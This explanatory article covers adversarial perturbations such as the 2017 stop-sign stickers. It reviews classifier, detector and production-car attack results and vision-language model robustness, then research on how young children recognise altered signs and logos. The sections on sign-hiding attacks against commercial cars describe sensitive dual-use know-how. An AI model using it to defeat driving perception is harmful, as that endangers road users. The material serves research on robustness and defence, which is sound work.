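# Why people are not uniformly immune to adversarial perturbations such as stickers on stop signs

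## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what have stickers on stop signs done to machines?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually computed, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. In a digital photograph, the change can be too faint for anyone to see. On a physical object, it has to be strong enough for a camera to record. The best-known physical case is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. In 2017, a group of American computer scientists photographed such a sign from fifteen positions, and a program that classifies road signs labelled every photograph "Speed Limit 45". People who retell the result tend to add that no human would make the same mistake.

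The 2017 experiment had no human participants, so it cannot support that remark, and some later experiments count against it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that perturbations designed to fool image classifiers also shifted the answers of adults who saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second. Stickers that fool one program often have no effect on another, and when researchers tried the best-known attacks on four production cars, three displayed the right sign every time.

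### Classifiers, detectors and the size of a change

A classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, with a score for each label called its confidence. A detector takes a whole scene, proposes boxes around the parts that might hold an object, and then labels each box, so its last step is a kind of classifier. A road-sign classifier must return some road sign for any picture it receives, so it can mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A detector can make the same mistake, but it can also miss the stop sign entirely.

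Nearly all the systems discussed here are neural networks: programs that compute an answer from pixel values through many layers of arithmetic, using multipliers (the weights) that a training procedure has tuned on labelled examples. Write x for an image, as a list of pixel values, y for its correct label and f(x) for the label that the classifier returns. Suppose the classifier starts out right, so that f(x) = y. A change δ, added pixel by pixel, is an adversarial perturbation if somebody has chosen it so that

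f(x + δ) ≠ y, while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and its upper limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Researchers call the altered image x + δ an adversarial example, and they call the attempt to produce one an attack, even when they are only testing their own software. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, such as "Speed Limit 45" for a stop sign.

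Two common norms are the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A four-pixel image can show how they differ. Its pixels have brightness 100, 104, 110 and 116 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A toy classifier adds the first and third values, subtracts the second and fourth, and answers "stop" if the result is negative and "speed limit" if it is positive. The unaltered image scores 100 − 104 + 110 − 116 = −10, so the classifier answers "stop".

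| Change δ | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −4, 4, −4) | 4 | 8 | 6 | speed limit |
| (4, 4, −4, −4) | 4 | 8 | −10 | stop |
| (0, 0, 8, 0) | 8 | 8 | −2 | stop |
| (0, 0, 60, 0) | 60 | 60 | 50 | speed limit |

The Euclidean norm of the first change is √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 8. A budget of 4 in the maximum norm allows (4, −4, 4, −4) and (4, 4, −4, −4) but excludes the other two changes. A budget of 8 in the Euclidean norm also allows (0, 0, 8, 0). So readers need to know which norm was used to interpret a claim that a perturbation is "small".

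The perturbations in the top two rows are the same size by either measure, but only (4, −4, 4, −4) flips the answer, because it raises the pixels that count towards "speed limit" and lowers the ones that count against it. The rearranged version is a control perturbation, which is the same size as the adversarial one but not fitted to the classifier. Elsayed and colleagues made the same comparison on real networks, using the adversarial perturbation turned upside down as the control. On two networks that had not been used to compute them, the adversarial perturbations produced the intended wrong label in 57% to 89% of cases, while the upside-down copies changed the answer in fewer than 1.5%.

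A random distortion, such as noise, blur or dirt on the lens, has such a fit only by luck, and this becomes less likely as images get larger. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. If the toy rule were applied to all of them, changing each number by 4 in the worst direction would move the score by 12,288, while changing each by 4 in a random direction would typically move it by about 220. A real network behaves roughly like a simple sum over small changes, though it is more complex, and this is why an attacker can get a large effect from differences that no viewer would notice.

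The perturbation in the last row of the table is closer to a sticker because it changes one pixel a lot and leaves the rest alone. Sticker studies mostly restrict where on the object the change can go rather than how noticeable it can be, so a viewer can easily see it.

### Whose mistake counts

Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that somebody designed to cause a mistake. Many people understand the term to mean a picture on which machines and people disagree, but this definition doesn't require disagreement with human judgment. If it did, a person's answer would be right by stipulation, so nobody could construct an adversarial example for a person, and people would be immune by definition. Elsayed and colleagues also reject a requirement that the change be imperceptible. A change that altered what a person took the picture to show would be one that the person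 had in some sense perceived, so this requirement would also exempt people automatically.

Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime. The answer doesn't depend on what people say, and people in a hurry would probably do badly. Photographs are harder, because it is not obvious what the true class of an altered picture is. By convention, the paper uses the label people gave the unaltered picture, assuming that a small perturbation doesn't change the true class. The correct labels therefore come from people who had a clean image and plenty of time, and a person who sees an altered image only briefly can get them wrong. A stop sign is an easier case than most photographs because a road authority put it there as a stop sign, so a driver who takes it for something else is mistaken in the same sense as a classifier that does.

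An attacker needs the target network's weights (white-box access) to compute a perturbation directly. Without them (black-box access), the attacker can compute the perturbation on another network and see whether it also works on the target. It often does, which is called transfer. Elsayed and colleagues review evidence that adversarial examples made for one network can work on a network with a different design or different training images, and even on another type of program, such as a decision tree. Images computed against five networks at once are more likely to work on a sixth. From this point of view, the human visual system is another black box, so researchers could test experimentally whether adversarial examples transfer to people.

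The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers adversarially perturb the training images and train the network to label them correctly. A network trained this way is called robust-trained, and any other is called ordinary. Perturbations made against the two kinds also look different to people, as a later section explains. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) notes that defences of this sort often fail against unfamiliar attacks and lower accuracy on unaltered images.

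### The stop sign of 2017

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked two road-sign classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN, a small network trained on about 4,000 pictures of 17 common American signs, classified 91% of its test pictures correctly. For GTSRB-CNN, they used a public design for German signs but replaced the German stop signs in its data with American ones, because they had no German sign to experiment on. This network scored 95.7% on its test set and 99.4% on the group's own 181 photographs of stop signs. Both networks use images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

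Earlier attacks mostly altered digital files. This group wanted a perturbation that would keep working on a real object as the camera moved, so they optimised it over many views of the sign at once. They made the stickers look like graffiti or abstract art, expecting passers-by to ignore vandalism, and they describe the perturbation as hiding "in the human psyche". They also tried a full-size poster that covers the sign and looks like a faded copy of it.

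In the laboratory test, the group photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the drive-by test, they fixed a phone to a car, filmed a straight approach from about 250 feet at no more than 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. A picture counted towards the score only if the classifier classified the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions, which LISA-CNN always did.

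| Classifier | Alteration | Target label | Laboratory photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Rectangular stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers in the shape of letters | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | – |
| LISA-CNN | Poster over the whole sign | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| GTSRB-CNN | Rectangular stickers | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

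These success rates are more impressive than the same rates for any wrong label would be, because the attacks were targeted and the network had to settle on one particular speed limit. The group got similar results on household objects with Inception-v3, a widely used general classifier. One sticker made it label a microwave as a phone in 90% of photographs, and another made it label a coffee mug as a cash machine in 71.4%.

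The percentages come from small samples, though, and the famous 100% is based on fifteen photographs of one sign. The wrong answers were also not always confident. LISA-CNN read the bare sign as "Stop" with an average confidence of 96.8%, and the stickered sign as "Speed Limit 45" with an average of 62.4%. "Stop" was still the runner-up in 13 of the 15 photographs. An earlier version of the work, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), reports that the attack failed in the drive-by tests only within about 5 feet of the sign, where the classifiers went back to "Stop". It notes that a car that close could no longer act on the correction.

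The design limits what the experiment can show in two ways. The group cropped the pictures by hand so that the sign filled the frame, and the success rates fell when they cropped at random. They also compared the stickered signs only with a bare sign, and not with one that had the same area of sticker in arbitrary places, so the results don't separate the effect of the computation from the effect of covering part of the word. The lettered stickers fooled the network less often than the rectangles did, and Evtimov and colleagues suspect that the letters fell on parts of the sign that affect the network's classification less. This hints that placement matters, but both perturbations were computed, so the comparison doesn't show how well arbitrary stickers would work.

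Evtimov and colleagues did not test any people. They "believe" that the attacks are inconspicuous, and they "hypothesize" that a casual observer would not notice the poster. They list user studies as future work, to find out whether observers can tell the stickers from ordinary vandalism. Even those studies would test whether drivers find the stickers suspicious, while the popular remark is about whether drivers still read STOP. The group assumed that they do, and the experiment could not test that assumption. For an adult with a clear view, the assumption is very likely right, because the octagon, the red and most of the lettering are still visible.

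### Detectors

The first serious objection came from Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017). In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the pictures. In the videos, they found signs altered with stickers or posters about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues thought the result was so clear that they saw no point in a significance test.

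They give several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool than a classifier. A detector has to find the sign first, and the boxes it draws are never quite centred, so a perturbation must keep working as it shifts about inside the box. YOLO also bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as the classifiers of 2017 used, which gives it more of the sign to work from. It also uses some of the sign's surroundings, which close cropping removes.

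Lu and colleagues also found the sticker result odd on theoretical grounds. A classifier that does well on ordinary test images can be wrong in only a tiny part of the space of possible images, yet a search finds an error near almost any picture. They imagined the errors as bubbles or tubes running through that space. A sticker that works from every distance and angle would need a whole sheet of errors matching the way the image changes with viewpoint, and they saw no good reason why a network's errors should line up like that. They preferred the explanation that cropping and resizing had removed most of the geometric variation before the classifier received the image.

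In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), the same group had already reported that their own altered stop signs, printed on ordinary office paper and photographed from close up, failed to fool detectors. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that defeats a detector, not that detectors are immune.

Less than a year later, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) overturned that position in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They now tried to make the detector miss the stop sign rather than mistake it for another sign. They also allowed for shifts in the sign's position and rotation, which Lu and colleagues' argument suggested would be necessary. They computed the perturbations on YOLO v2, then ran the same videos, which started 30 feet from the sign, through Faster R-CNN to measure transfer. The table gives the share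 of video frames in which the detector reported no stop sign.

| Detector | Alteration | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Detectors are vulnerable, but how well an attack works depends heavily on circumstances. The transfer rates of 85.9% indoors and 40.2% outdoors are for a poster that covers the entire face of the sign. Stickers fooled Faster R-CNN outdoors in fewer than one frame in five, and that test is the closest to an unknown car meeting a vandalised sign. Eykholt and colleagues expect a real system to go by the majority of frames, and a car that did so would have detected the sign. They also note that the attack fails when poor light, distance or sharp angles blur the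 fine detail of the perturbation but leave the sign's overall shape and colour visible.

### Production cars

The work described so far concerned software on a researcher's computer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs. For some years, each such demonstration involved only one car, so it provided little evidence about others.

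*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, tested four cars, all recent models from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits, and one recognises both. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that aim to hide a sign, including the algorithm behind the 2017 stickers, and computed each attack on two different detectors. They then drove the cars past the altered signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure, three times for each combination.

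Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect and the other two worked in all three runs. That is a success rate of 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between academic models. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, whose speed-limit display kept working normally. The published transfer rates were a poor guide to these results. One success used the 2017 algorithm, which had the lowest reported rate of the three (18.9%), while the attack with the highest (89.8%) had no effect on any car.

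Part of the reason may be a feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Once a system with this feature has detected a sign, it keeps the result until the car has passed the sign's location. To test for it, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose that a car gets ten chances to detect a sign, and that an attack works at each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The hiding attack then succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, while the false sign is practically certain to register. Real frames are not independent, so this is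 only a sketch. In Wang and colleagues' fuller calculation, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% also drop, to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

Memorization cannot be the whole explanation, because the car that lost the sign in two of the tests has the memory feature, while the only other car that recognises stop signs lacks it and never lost the sign. Something else about the second car's software must have protected it, but the manufacturers don't publish how their systems work. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that three runs per combination is a small number. The safest conclusion is that the classic stickers can defeat at least one car model on sale today, but usually fail.

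### Altered signs since 2025

The asymmetry between hiding a sign and inventing one seems to hold up. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports driving two production vehicles past images made with a text-to-image generator. The images made the dashboards display a speed limit of 5 km/h or a "Children Crossing" sign, with an overall success rate of 97% over ten runs per scenario. This part of the work did not include stop signs, partly because one of the cars does not recognise them. Still, the result is strong evidence that some academic attacks work on commercial systems outside the laboratory.

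Some newer sticker results are weaker than they sound. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for a single sticker position that would work on any sign, and report that LISA-CNN, again the small classifier of 2017, gave wrong labels with confidence up to about 90%. They altered three Street View pictures on screen (a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign), and tested the position on the same three pictures they had used to find it. With a single black sticker, confidence in the wrong labels rose as the sticker got bigger, which Etim and Szefer explain by the amount of sign it hides. Some stickers measured up to half the sign's width and height. At that size the result has as much to do with covering the sign as with adversarial perturbation, and a person might begin to have trouble as well. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which puts patches around the edge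 of the sign, used physical prints, but they were on A4 paper, far smaller than a road sign, and were tested against research classifiers.

More importantly, the systems under attack have changed since 2017. Developers of driving software have begun to use vision-language models, which take in images and text together and can answer questions about a scene in words. These models might be harder to defeat with stickers because they have some broader knowledge of what stop signs are, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues found support for this. They adapted such models to driving tasks, including sign recognition, and compared them under attack with conventional networks. The conventional networks' accuracy dropped by 33% to 74%, while the vision-language models' accuracy dropped by less than 8% on average, even though they had no adversarial training.

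MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to pass some of that advantage on to small classifiers. They started from the fact that, nine years after the stop-sign experiment, classifiers with high accuracy on unaltered signs remain vulnerable to printed patches. During training they tied the visual features of each sign to a written description of it, then discarded the language part, so the finished classifier runs no slower than before. On standard sign datasets, the method raised accuracy by up to 12.5 percentage points under adversarial shadows and up to 13.2 under manipulated light. It was the only one of the ten methods they evaluated that improved robustness in every combination of attack, network and dataset.

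Other work from 2026 is less encouraging about vision-language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still lists physical patches among the major concerns for driving systems that use these models. The most careful comparison is *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026), which tests vision-language models and six detectors on the same benchmark of adversarial patches. It includes the control that the 2017 experiment lacked, a plain grey patch. An image counts toward the score only if the model still finds the object with the grey patch on it, so the remaining failures come almost entirely from the patch's pattern rather than from its covering part of the object.

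By that measure, two of the vision-language models, InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B, failed on 57.7% and 55.2% of the images, worse than two of the six detectors. With one pattern, AdvT-Shirt, they failed on 100% and 97.6%. Without a patch, every model in the comparison had located at least 95% of the objects. Another vision-language model, MiniCPM-V 4.6, failed on only 9.2% overall. These figures cover the whole benchmark, not just stop signs.

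The study attributes part of the difference between models to their output format. The two worst models begin each answer with a fixed marker that announces a located object, and a patch can remove the object from the answer just by making that marker improbable. A model that replies in free text has no single marker to suppress. The most robust models in the benchmark include both detectors and vision-language models, so the family a system belongs to is a poor guide to how well it withstands a patch.

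## Would stickers on a stop sign mislead a young child?

No published experiment appears to have shown young children a stop sign with stickers on it and asked them what it was. Any answer is therefore an inference, and the best evidence for it comes from research on environmental print, which means words that people see in daily life with their usual colour, shape and setting, such as logos, food labels and road signs. Since the 1980s, psychologists have removed the setting, picture or colour from such words, or changed some of the letters, and asked children aged three to five what the word was. They were studying how reading begins, but a test of the stop sign would use much the same method.

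The results suggest that black and white stickers would not mislead a child who already knows the sign, as long as the red octagon stays in view. A new colour or outline might well mislead the child. A child who cannot read yet would probably not notice if somebody changed the letters.

### Why a child might not stop

Suppose a four-year-old in a street game walks past a stop sign with stickers on it. She may never have learned the sign, or she may know it but not recognise it with the stickers on. She may also recognise it without knowing that it means stop, or understand it and keep walking anyway. Only failing to recognise the altered sign is an error of perception, like the classifiers' mistake. The other failures come from missing knowledge, inattention or a lack of self-control, and would happen at a clean sign too.

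A simple test could easily confuse failing to recognise a stop sign with not knowing the rule or not obeying it. In an invented example, 80% of a group of four-year-olds know the stop sign, 75% of those know it means they must stop, and 70% of the children who know the rule obey it. Then 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7, or 42%, stop at a clean sign. If stickers kept one in twenty of the children who know the sign from recognising it, the figure would drop to about 40%. An experimenter who used only stickered signs would see about 60% of the children walk past and might blame the stickers, which account for only about two of those 60 percentage points.

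A good test would first show each child the clean sign and continue only with those who recognise it, much as Eykholt and colleagues did with their classifiers. It would also need a control sign with the same stickers in other places.

The result also depends on how the question is asked. A child can answer "a stop sign with stickers on it", while a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. Asking the child to choose between pictures of a stop sign and a speed-limit sign would be closer to the classifier's task, but a child who knew neither sign would still be right half the time by guessing.

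Researchers who study environmental print have had the same difficulty with scoring. *Do Preschool Children Learn to Read Words from Environmental Prints?* (Zhao et al., 2014) gave two points to a child who named a logo correctly and one point to a child who gave only a related answer, such as "hamburger" for KFC. The child who says "hamburger" has recognised the logo but failed to produce its name. Similarly, a child shown a stop sign might say "the cars wait", which a strict scorer would wrongly count as a failure to recognise the sign.

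It is hard to say how many three-year-olds know the stop sign. *Categories of Environmental Print* (Horner, 2005) tested 61 children aged three to five on 20 full-colour logos to see whether they knew some kinds better than others. Its subtitle is "All Logos Are Not Created Equal", so a child's knowledge of cereal boxes is a poor guide to the same child's knowledge of road signs. Children must also learn what the sign means. Adults take red on a sign to mean "stop" and yellow to mean "danger", but a toddler who shouts "stop!" at every red octagon may only be naming it.

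### What children go by

The classic experiment is by Masonheimer, Drum and Ehri (1984), in *Does Environmental Print Identification Lead Children into Word Reading?* They picked children aged three to five who could name at least eight out of ten familiar signs and labels. Nearly all of them, 96 children, could not yet read. The researchers photographed signs and product labels from the children's area and prepared three versions of each: the word in its full setting (a Pepsi label on the bottle, for instance), the word with only its logo, and the word without the logo. They asked the children what each picture said.

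With the full setting, 81% of the pre-readers identified the print, but only 67% did without the setting and 23% without the logo. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Attentional Bias Toward Visual Word Forms in the Environment*, cite the same experiment as finding that 94% of the children could not read the words in plain black type. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the drop, because these children knew the signs unusually well and had learned what they looked like without learning the words on them.

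Masonheimer and her colleagues then kept the logo but changed the letters, for example by replacing the P's in PEPSI with X's. The children usually didn't notice. This is the closest the older research comes to an altered stop sign, and the children's answer stayed the same because they weren't using the letters.

Zhao and colleagues studied which parts of a logo matter to children at different ages. They used Chinese because a child who knows a few letters of the alphabet can guess "McDonald's" from the M, but Chinese characters have no letters that stand for separate sounds. They chose the four logos that parents rated as most familiar (KFC, McDonald's, a brand of biscuit and a Beijing Olympics sign) and showed them to 92 kindergarten children aged three to five. Each logo came in four versions: in full colour, as a black-and-white copy, as the words alone in their original lettering, and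 as the words in ordinary type. The difference in score between successive versions measures how much the children relied on the part removed.

| Part removed | Children who relied on it most | Evidence that age makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 3-year-olds | Weak (p = 0.09) |
| Accompanying picture | 3- and 4-year-olds | Fairly good (p < 0.05) |
| Style of lettering | 5-year-olds | Weak (p = 0.06) |

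Here p is the probability of differences between the age groups at least this large if age had no effect. The pattern is plausible, since the five-year-olds were beginning to attend to the written form, but the details are uncertain because there were only four logos. We can be more confident that children of every age did better with any of the familiar versions than with ordinary type. Even a black-and-white logo helped, so the younger children cannot have relied on colour alone.

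Children do not ignore letters completely. Zhao and colleagues describe a training experiment in which preschool children learned to read words such as "McDonald's" faster than comparable words such as "Monster", although both were in plain print. The children had apparently remembered something about the written word, perhaps enough to help them learn it faster but not enough to notice a wrong letter in a familiar logo.

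An experiment by the reading researcher Philip Gough shows how arbitrary the cue a child uses to recognise a word can be. He taught 32 children four words from cards, one of which also had an inky thumbprint on it, and the children learned the word on the smudged card much faster than the others. A child who can't read can use the smudge to tell that card from the rest. A child who had learned the stop sign from a single vandalised example might rely on the stickers in the same way, and then hesitate at a clean sign. However, most children see many clean signs, which all share the red octagon.

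### Where children look

Eye-tracking helps explain why young children miss wrong letters. Zhao and colleagues (2018) recorded the gaze of 65 schoolchildren aged 7 to 11 as they looked at product logos, and compared the results with an earlier study of children aged 3 to 5. The schoolchildren took about half a second on average to look at the word. The preschool children took about 3.5 seconds, and only about a fifth of their fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) landed on the words. A car at 20 miles per hour covers about 100 feet in 3.5 seconds, so a small child in the back seat may pass a stop sign without looking at its letters.

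Among the schoolchildren, the surrounding picture and colour delayed the first look at the word by 201 milliseconds at age seven, compared with 93 at nine and 123 at eleven. Children who recognised more written words had a shorter delay, even after adjusting for age, so the habit of looking straight at the word seems to develop with reading skill.

In *Preschool Children with High Reading Ability Show Inversion Sensitivity to Words*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to an altered stop sign. They took ten logos familiar to Chinese preschool children and changed the words while keeping the backgrounds. Some pictures showed the right word upside down, and others showed a different word of similar shape, either upright or upside down. Thirty-seven children of about five looked freely at the pictures for four seconds each, then took a reading test scored out of 61. The better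 readers averaged 27 and the weaker readers 6.

The better readers spent more of their time looking at a familiar word when it was upside down, but the weaker readers showed no reliable difference. When words were replaced, the better readers also looked more often at the wrong words than at the right ones, while the weaker readers looked at both about equally often. It seems that a five-year-old who reads a little can notice a wrong word in a familiar logo, while one who doesn't read can look at the same logo without any sign of surprise.

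One measure went against the pattern. The weaker readers were quicker to look at the replaced words when those were upside down, so they were sensitive to the writing's orientation. Li and colleagues suspect that children react more to words that are very familiar or entirely new than to those in between, but they leave the matter open. More importantly, the experiment measured whether children's gaze changed, not whether they recognised the logos, and a child can stare at an upside-down word and still know that the sign is for KFC.

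The most recent study supports this. Xiao, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Orthographic knowledge mediates the link between environmental print attention and early reading*, tested 55 Chinese children between five and a little over six. The children spent roughly 17% of their looking time on the words when the logos were intact, compared with about 42% when the same words stood alone in ordinary type. Children who looked at the words in logos sooner and for longer were also better readers (the correlation between the delay before looking and the reading score was −0.56). For words in ordinary type, the delay had practically no relation to reading. The better readers therefore differed from the others in getting to the word despite the colours and pictures around it.

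Xiao and colleagues also asked the children to tell real words from made-up symbols of similar complexity. Their average performance corresponds to about 85% correct if both kinds of mistake are equally common. Many five-year-olds could therefore tell that squiggles on a stop sign are not writing, provided they looked at them. They would have much more trouble spotting one wrong letter in a word. The study is correlational, so it cannot show whether attention to logos makes children better readers or whether reading teaches them where to look.

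### How far road signs resemble logos

The label "logo" is a little misleading, because the ten items in the two recent Chinese studies include "no smoking" and "public toilet" signs, and the nine pictures in the earlier eye-tracking study of preschool children included a bus-stop sign. A no-smoking sign is much like a road sign, since it has a fixed design and gives an order. But none of these experiments gives separate recognition scores for such signs, so they show the general pattern only for logos and public signs combined.

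The stop sign also has no picture, unlike most logos. Its largest feature after the red octagon is the word, which could make children more likely to look at the letters. Zhao and colleagues (2018) describe an eye-tracking experiment that kept the words the same size but made the pictures around them either four times larger or four times smaller in area. Children who could not read looked at the words considerably more when the pictures were small. Picture size had less effect on children who had begun to read.

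Findings on plainer print also suggest that logo research may underestimate older preschoolers. *How reading begins* (Share and Gur, 1999) examined how children identify the names on their personal lockers at kindergarten. Most five-year-olds attended to the print, while most four-year-olds did not. A locker has less packaging around the name than a Pepsi can has around its brand, and children have a strong interest in finding their own. A stop sign probably falls between the two. It has little decoration, but its colour and outline identify it so reliably that a child doesn't need to study the letters.

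One reason to expect children to rely on colour and shape for stop signs, as they did in the logo experiments, is that every stop sign an American child sees has the same colour and outline, whereas food packaging designs change. But the experiments used the most familiar items the researchers could find, and a child may be less familiar with stop signs. Children would then be worse at recognising a stop sign from partial cues than the logo results suggest.

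### Stickers, colours and letters

The table lists predictions for three alterations, based on these findings and assuming the child recognises a clean stop sign. Nobody has tested these predictions on the stop sign itself.

| Alteration | Child who cannot read yet | Child who has begun to read |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white stickers on a red octagon | Still recognises the sign | Still recognises it, and may read any words on the stickers |
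| Another colour or outline, with STOP left as it was | May not recognise the sign, or may take it for another | Can fall back on the word |
| Other letters on a red octagon | Says "stop" and probably does not notice | May notice, more reliably as reading improves |

The sticker prediction is the safest of the three. The stickers of 2017 left the colour, outline and post unchanged, and a young child most likely recognises the sign by these. The stickers covered parts of the letters, but that matters very little to a child who cannot read. Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self Driving Cars* (2017) described one version with added words that made the sign read "Love Stop Hate". A child who cannot read would see the added words as white marks on a red sign, and a child who can read would still find STOP in the middle.

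A sticker large enough to hide the sign's outline would still deprive a child of an important cue. A small child might also be so interested in the stickers that she talks about them and never mentions the sign. Neither case would show that a pattern computed to fool LISA-CNN is especially misleading to children, and the research on environmental print gives no reason to expect that it is.

Changing the colour or outline disrupts the cues that the child does use. When Masonheimer and her colleagues removed the logo, two thirds of the children who had managed without the setting could no longer identify the word, assuming that those who succeeded without the logo had also succeeded without the setting. A three-year-old might similarly fail to identify a blue octagon that still reads STOP. An adult would find it odd but could read the word.

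This prediction is less certain than it looks, because the experiments removed cues without replacing them with misleading ones. A grey logo gives the child less information, whereas a blue sign may remind the child of some other sign. The effect could be worse than that of a black-and-white copy, or milder, since the octagon and the post at the corner would remain. It is even harder to predict from logos what would happen if the outline changed and the red stayed. Experiments with distorted pictures and disguised objects are a better guide to that case.

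A child who cannot read yet recognises a stop sign by its colour and shape, and so does not notice when the letters change. If vandals turn STOP into SXOP, a child who says "stop" is right, because it is still a stop sign, and the child's answer is as steady as an adult's. But if somebody printed GO on a red octagon for a game, the same child would probably still say "stop" and be wrong. The classifiers of 2017 made the opposite error, changing their answer when the sign's meaning had stayed the same.

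## How do young children cope with distorted pictures and disguised objects?

The logo experiments mostly removed familiar cues, whereas a sticker adds something to an object and leaves most of it in place. In two lines of research closer to the sticker case, psychologists have shown children photographs degraded by noise, smearing or reduction to pure black and white, and have put hats on strangers, a mask on a cat and, in a story, a white stripe on a raccoon. Children of four or five cope well with noise, about as well as adults once we allow for what they have yet to learn. They do much worse when an alteration destroys an object's edges, or when a stranger's face appears with a different hat.

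### Noisy and smeared photographs

*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) gives the fullest comparison between children and machines. The researchers tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 from schools in Bern, and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patch of noise to cut short its processing (a masked presentation). The child then pointed to one of 16 icons on a card, such as a dog, a truck or a clock. To keep four-year-olds interested, the researchers made the task a game in which a spy or a safari guide earned coins and stars.

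One group saw photographs in which a program had randomly turned 10%, 20% or 35% of the pixels black or white. Another saw eidolon distortions, which randomly shift the fine structure of a picture so that it looks smeared. Both groups also saw plain grey versions.

The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, scored lower than adults at every level of distortion. But they also scored lower on the plain grey pictures, so the raw scores don't show how much harm the distortion did. Huber and colleagues therefore report two measures. Absolute accuracy is the share of pictures the child gets right. Normalised accuracy divides that share by the same group's accuracy on the undistorted pictures:

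normalised accuracy = accuracy with distortion ÷ accuracy without distortion.

Under pixel noise, 4- to 6-year-olds lost accuracy at the same rate as adults, and under eidolon distortion at very nearly the same rate. As an invented example, suppose that adults recognise 96% of clean pictures and 72% of noisy ones, while five-year-olds recognise 72% and 54%. The children are 18 points behind on the noisy pictures, but both groups have kept three quarters of their accuracy on clean pictures.

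Normalised accuracy can make poor performance look good. A child who pointed at random would score 6.25% with or without noise and so would get a perfect normalised score, which is why Huber and colleagues give both measures. The 4- to 6-year-olds scored far above 6.25%, so guessing doesn't explain their result.

Much of the children's shortfall came from a few categories. On undistorted pictures of clocks, adults were right 96.66% of the time and the youngest children 36.36%, while on aeroplanes the children nearly matched the adults. A test with only noisy clocks could not have shown that children struggle with clocks even without distortion, just as a test with only stickered signs can't show whether the stickers cause the errors.

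It is imprecise to say the children did "not know" clocks, though. Before the test, every child saw a typical example of each category and its matching icon, so they had all seen at least one clock. They may have known an ordinary wall clock but not unusual ones, or they may have needed more than 300 milliseconds to take in the unusual ones.

The comparison with adults is also less precise than one might expect from 23,474 answers. Only three adults took part in each experiment, and the error bars understate the uncertainty because they treat every answer as independent, although answers from the same child tend to be correlated. The conclusion that robustness is "essentially in place by the age of five" is safest if limited to these two distortions.

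### Shape, texture and the pattern of mistakes

A third group of children saw pictures in which shape and surface disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Either answer counted as correct, because the aim was to see which cue the child followed. The shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 0.88 for the 4- to 6-year-olds and ranged from about 0.88 to 0.97 across all the human age groups. All five networks in the comparison, even those with the most training data, had a lower shape bias than people of any age.

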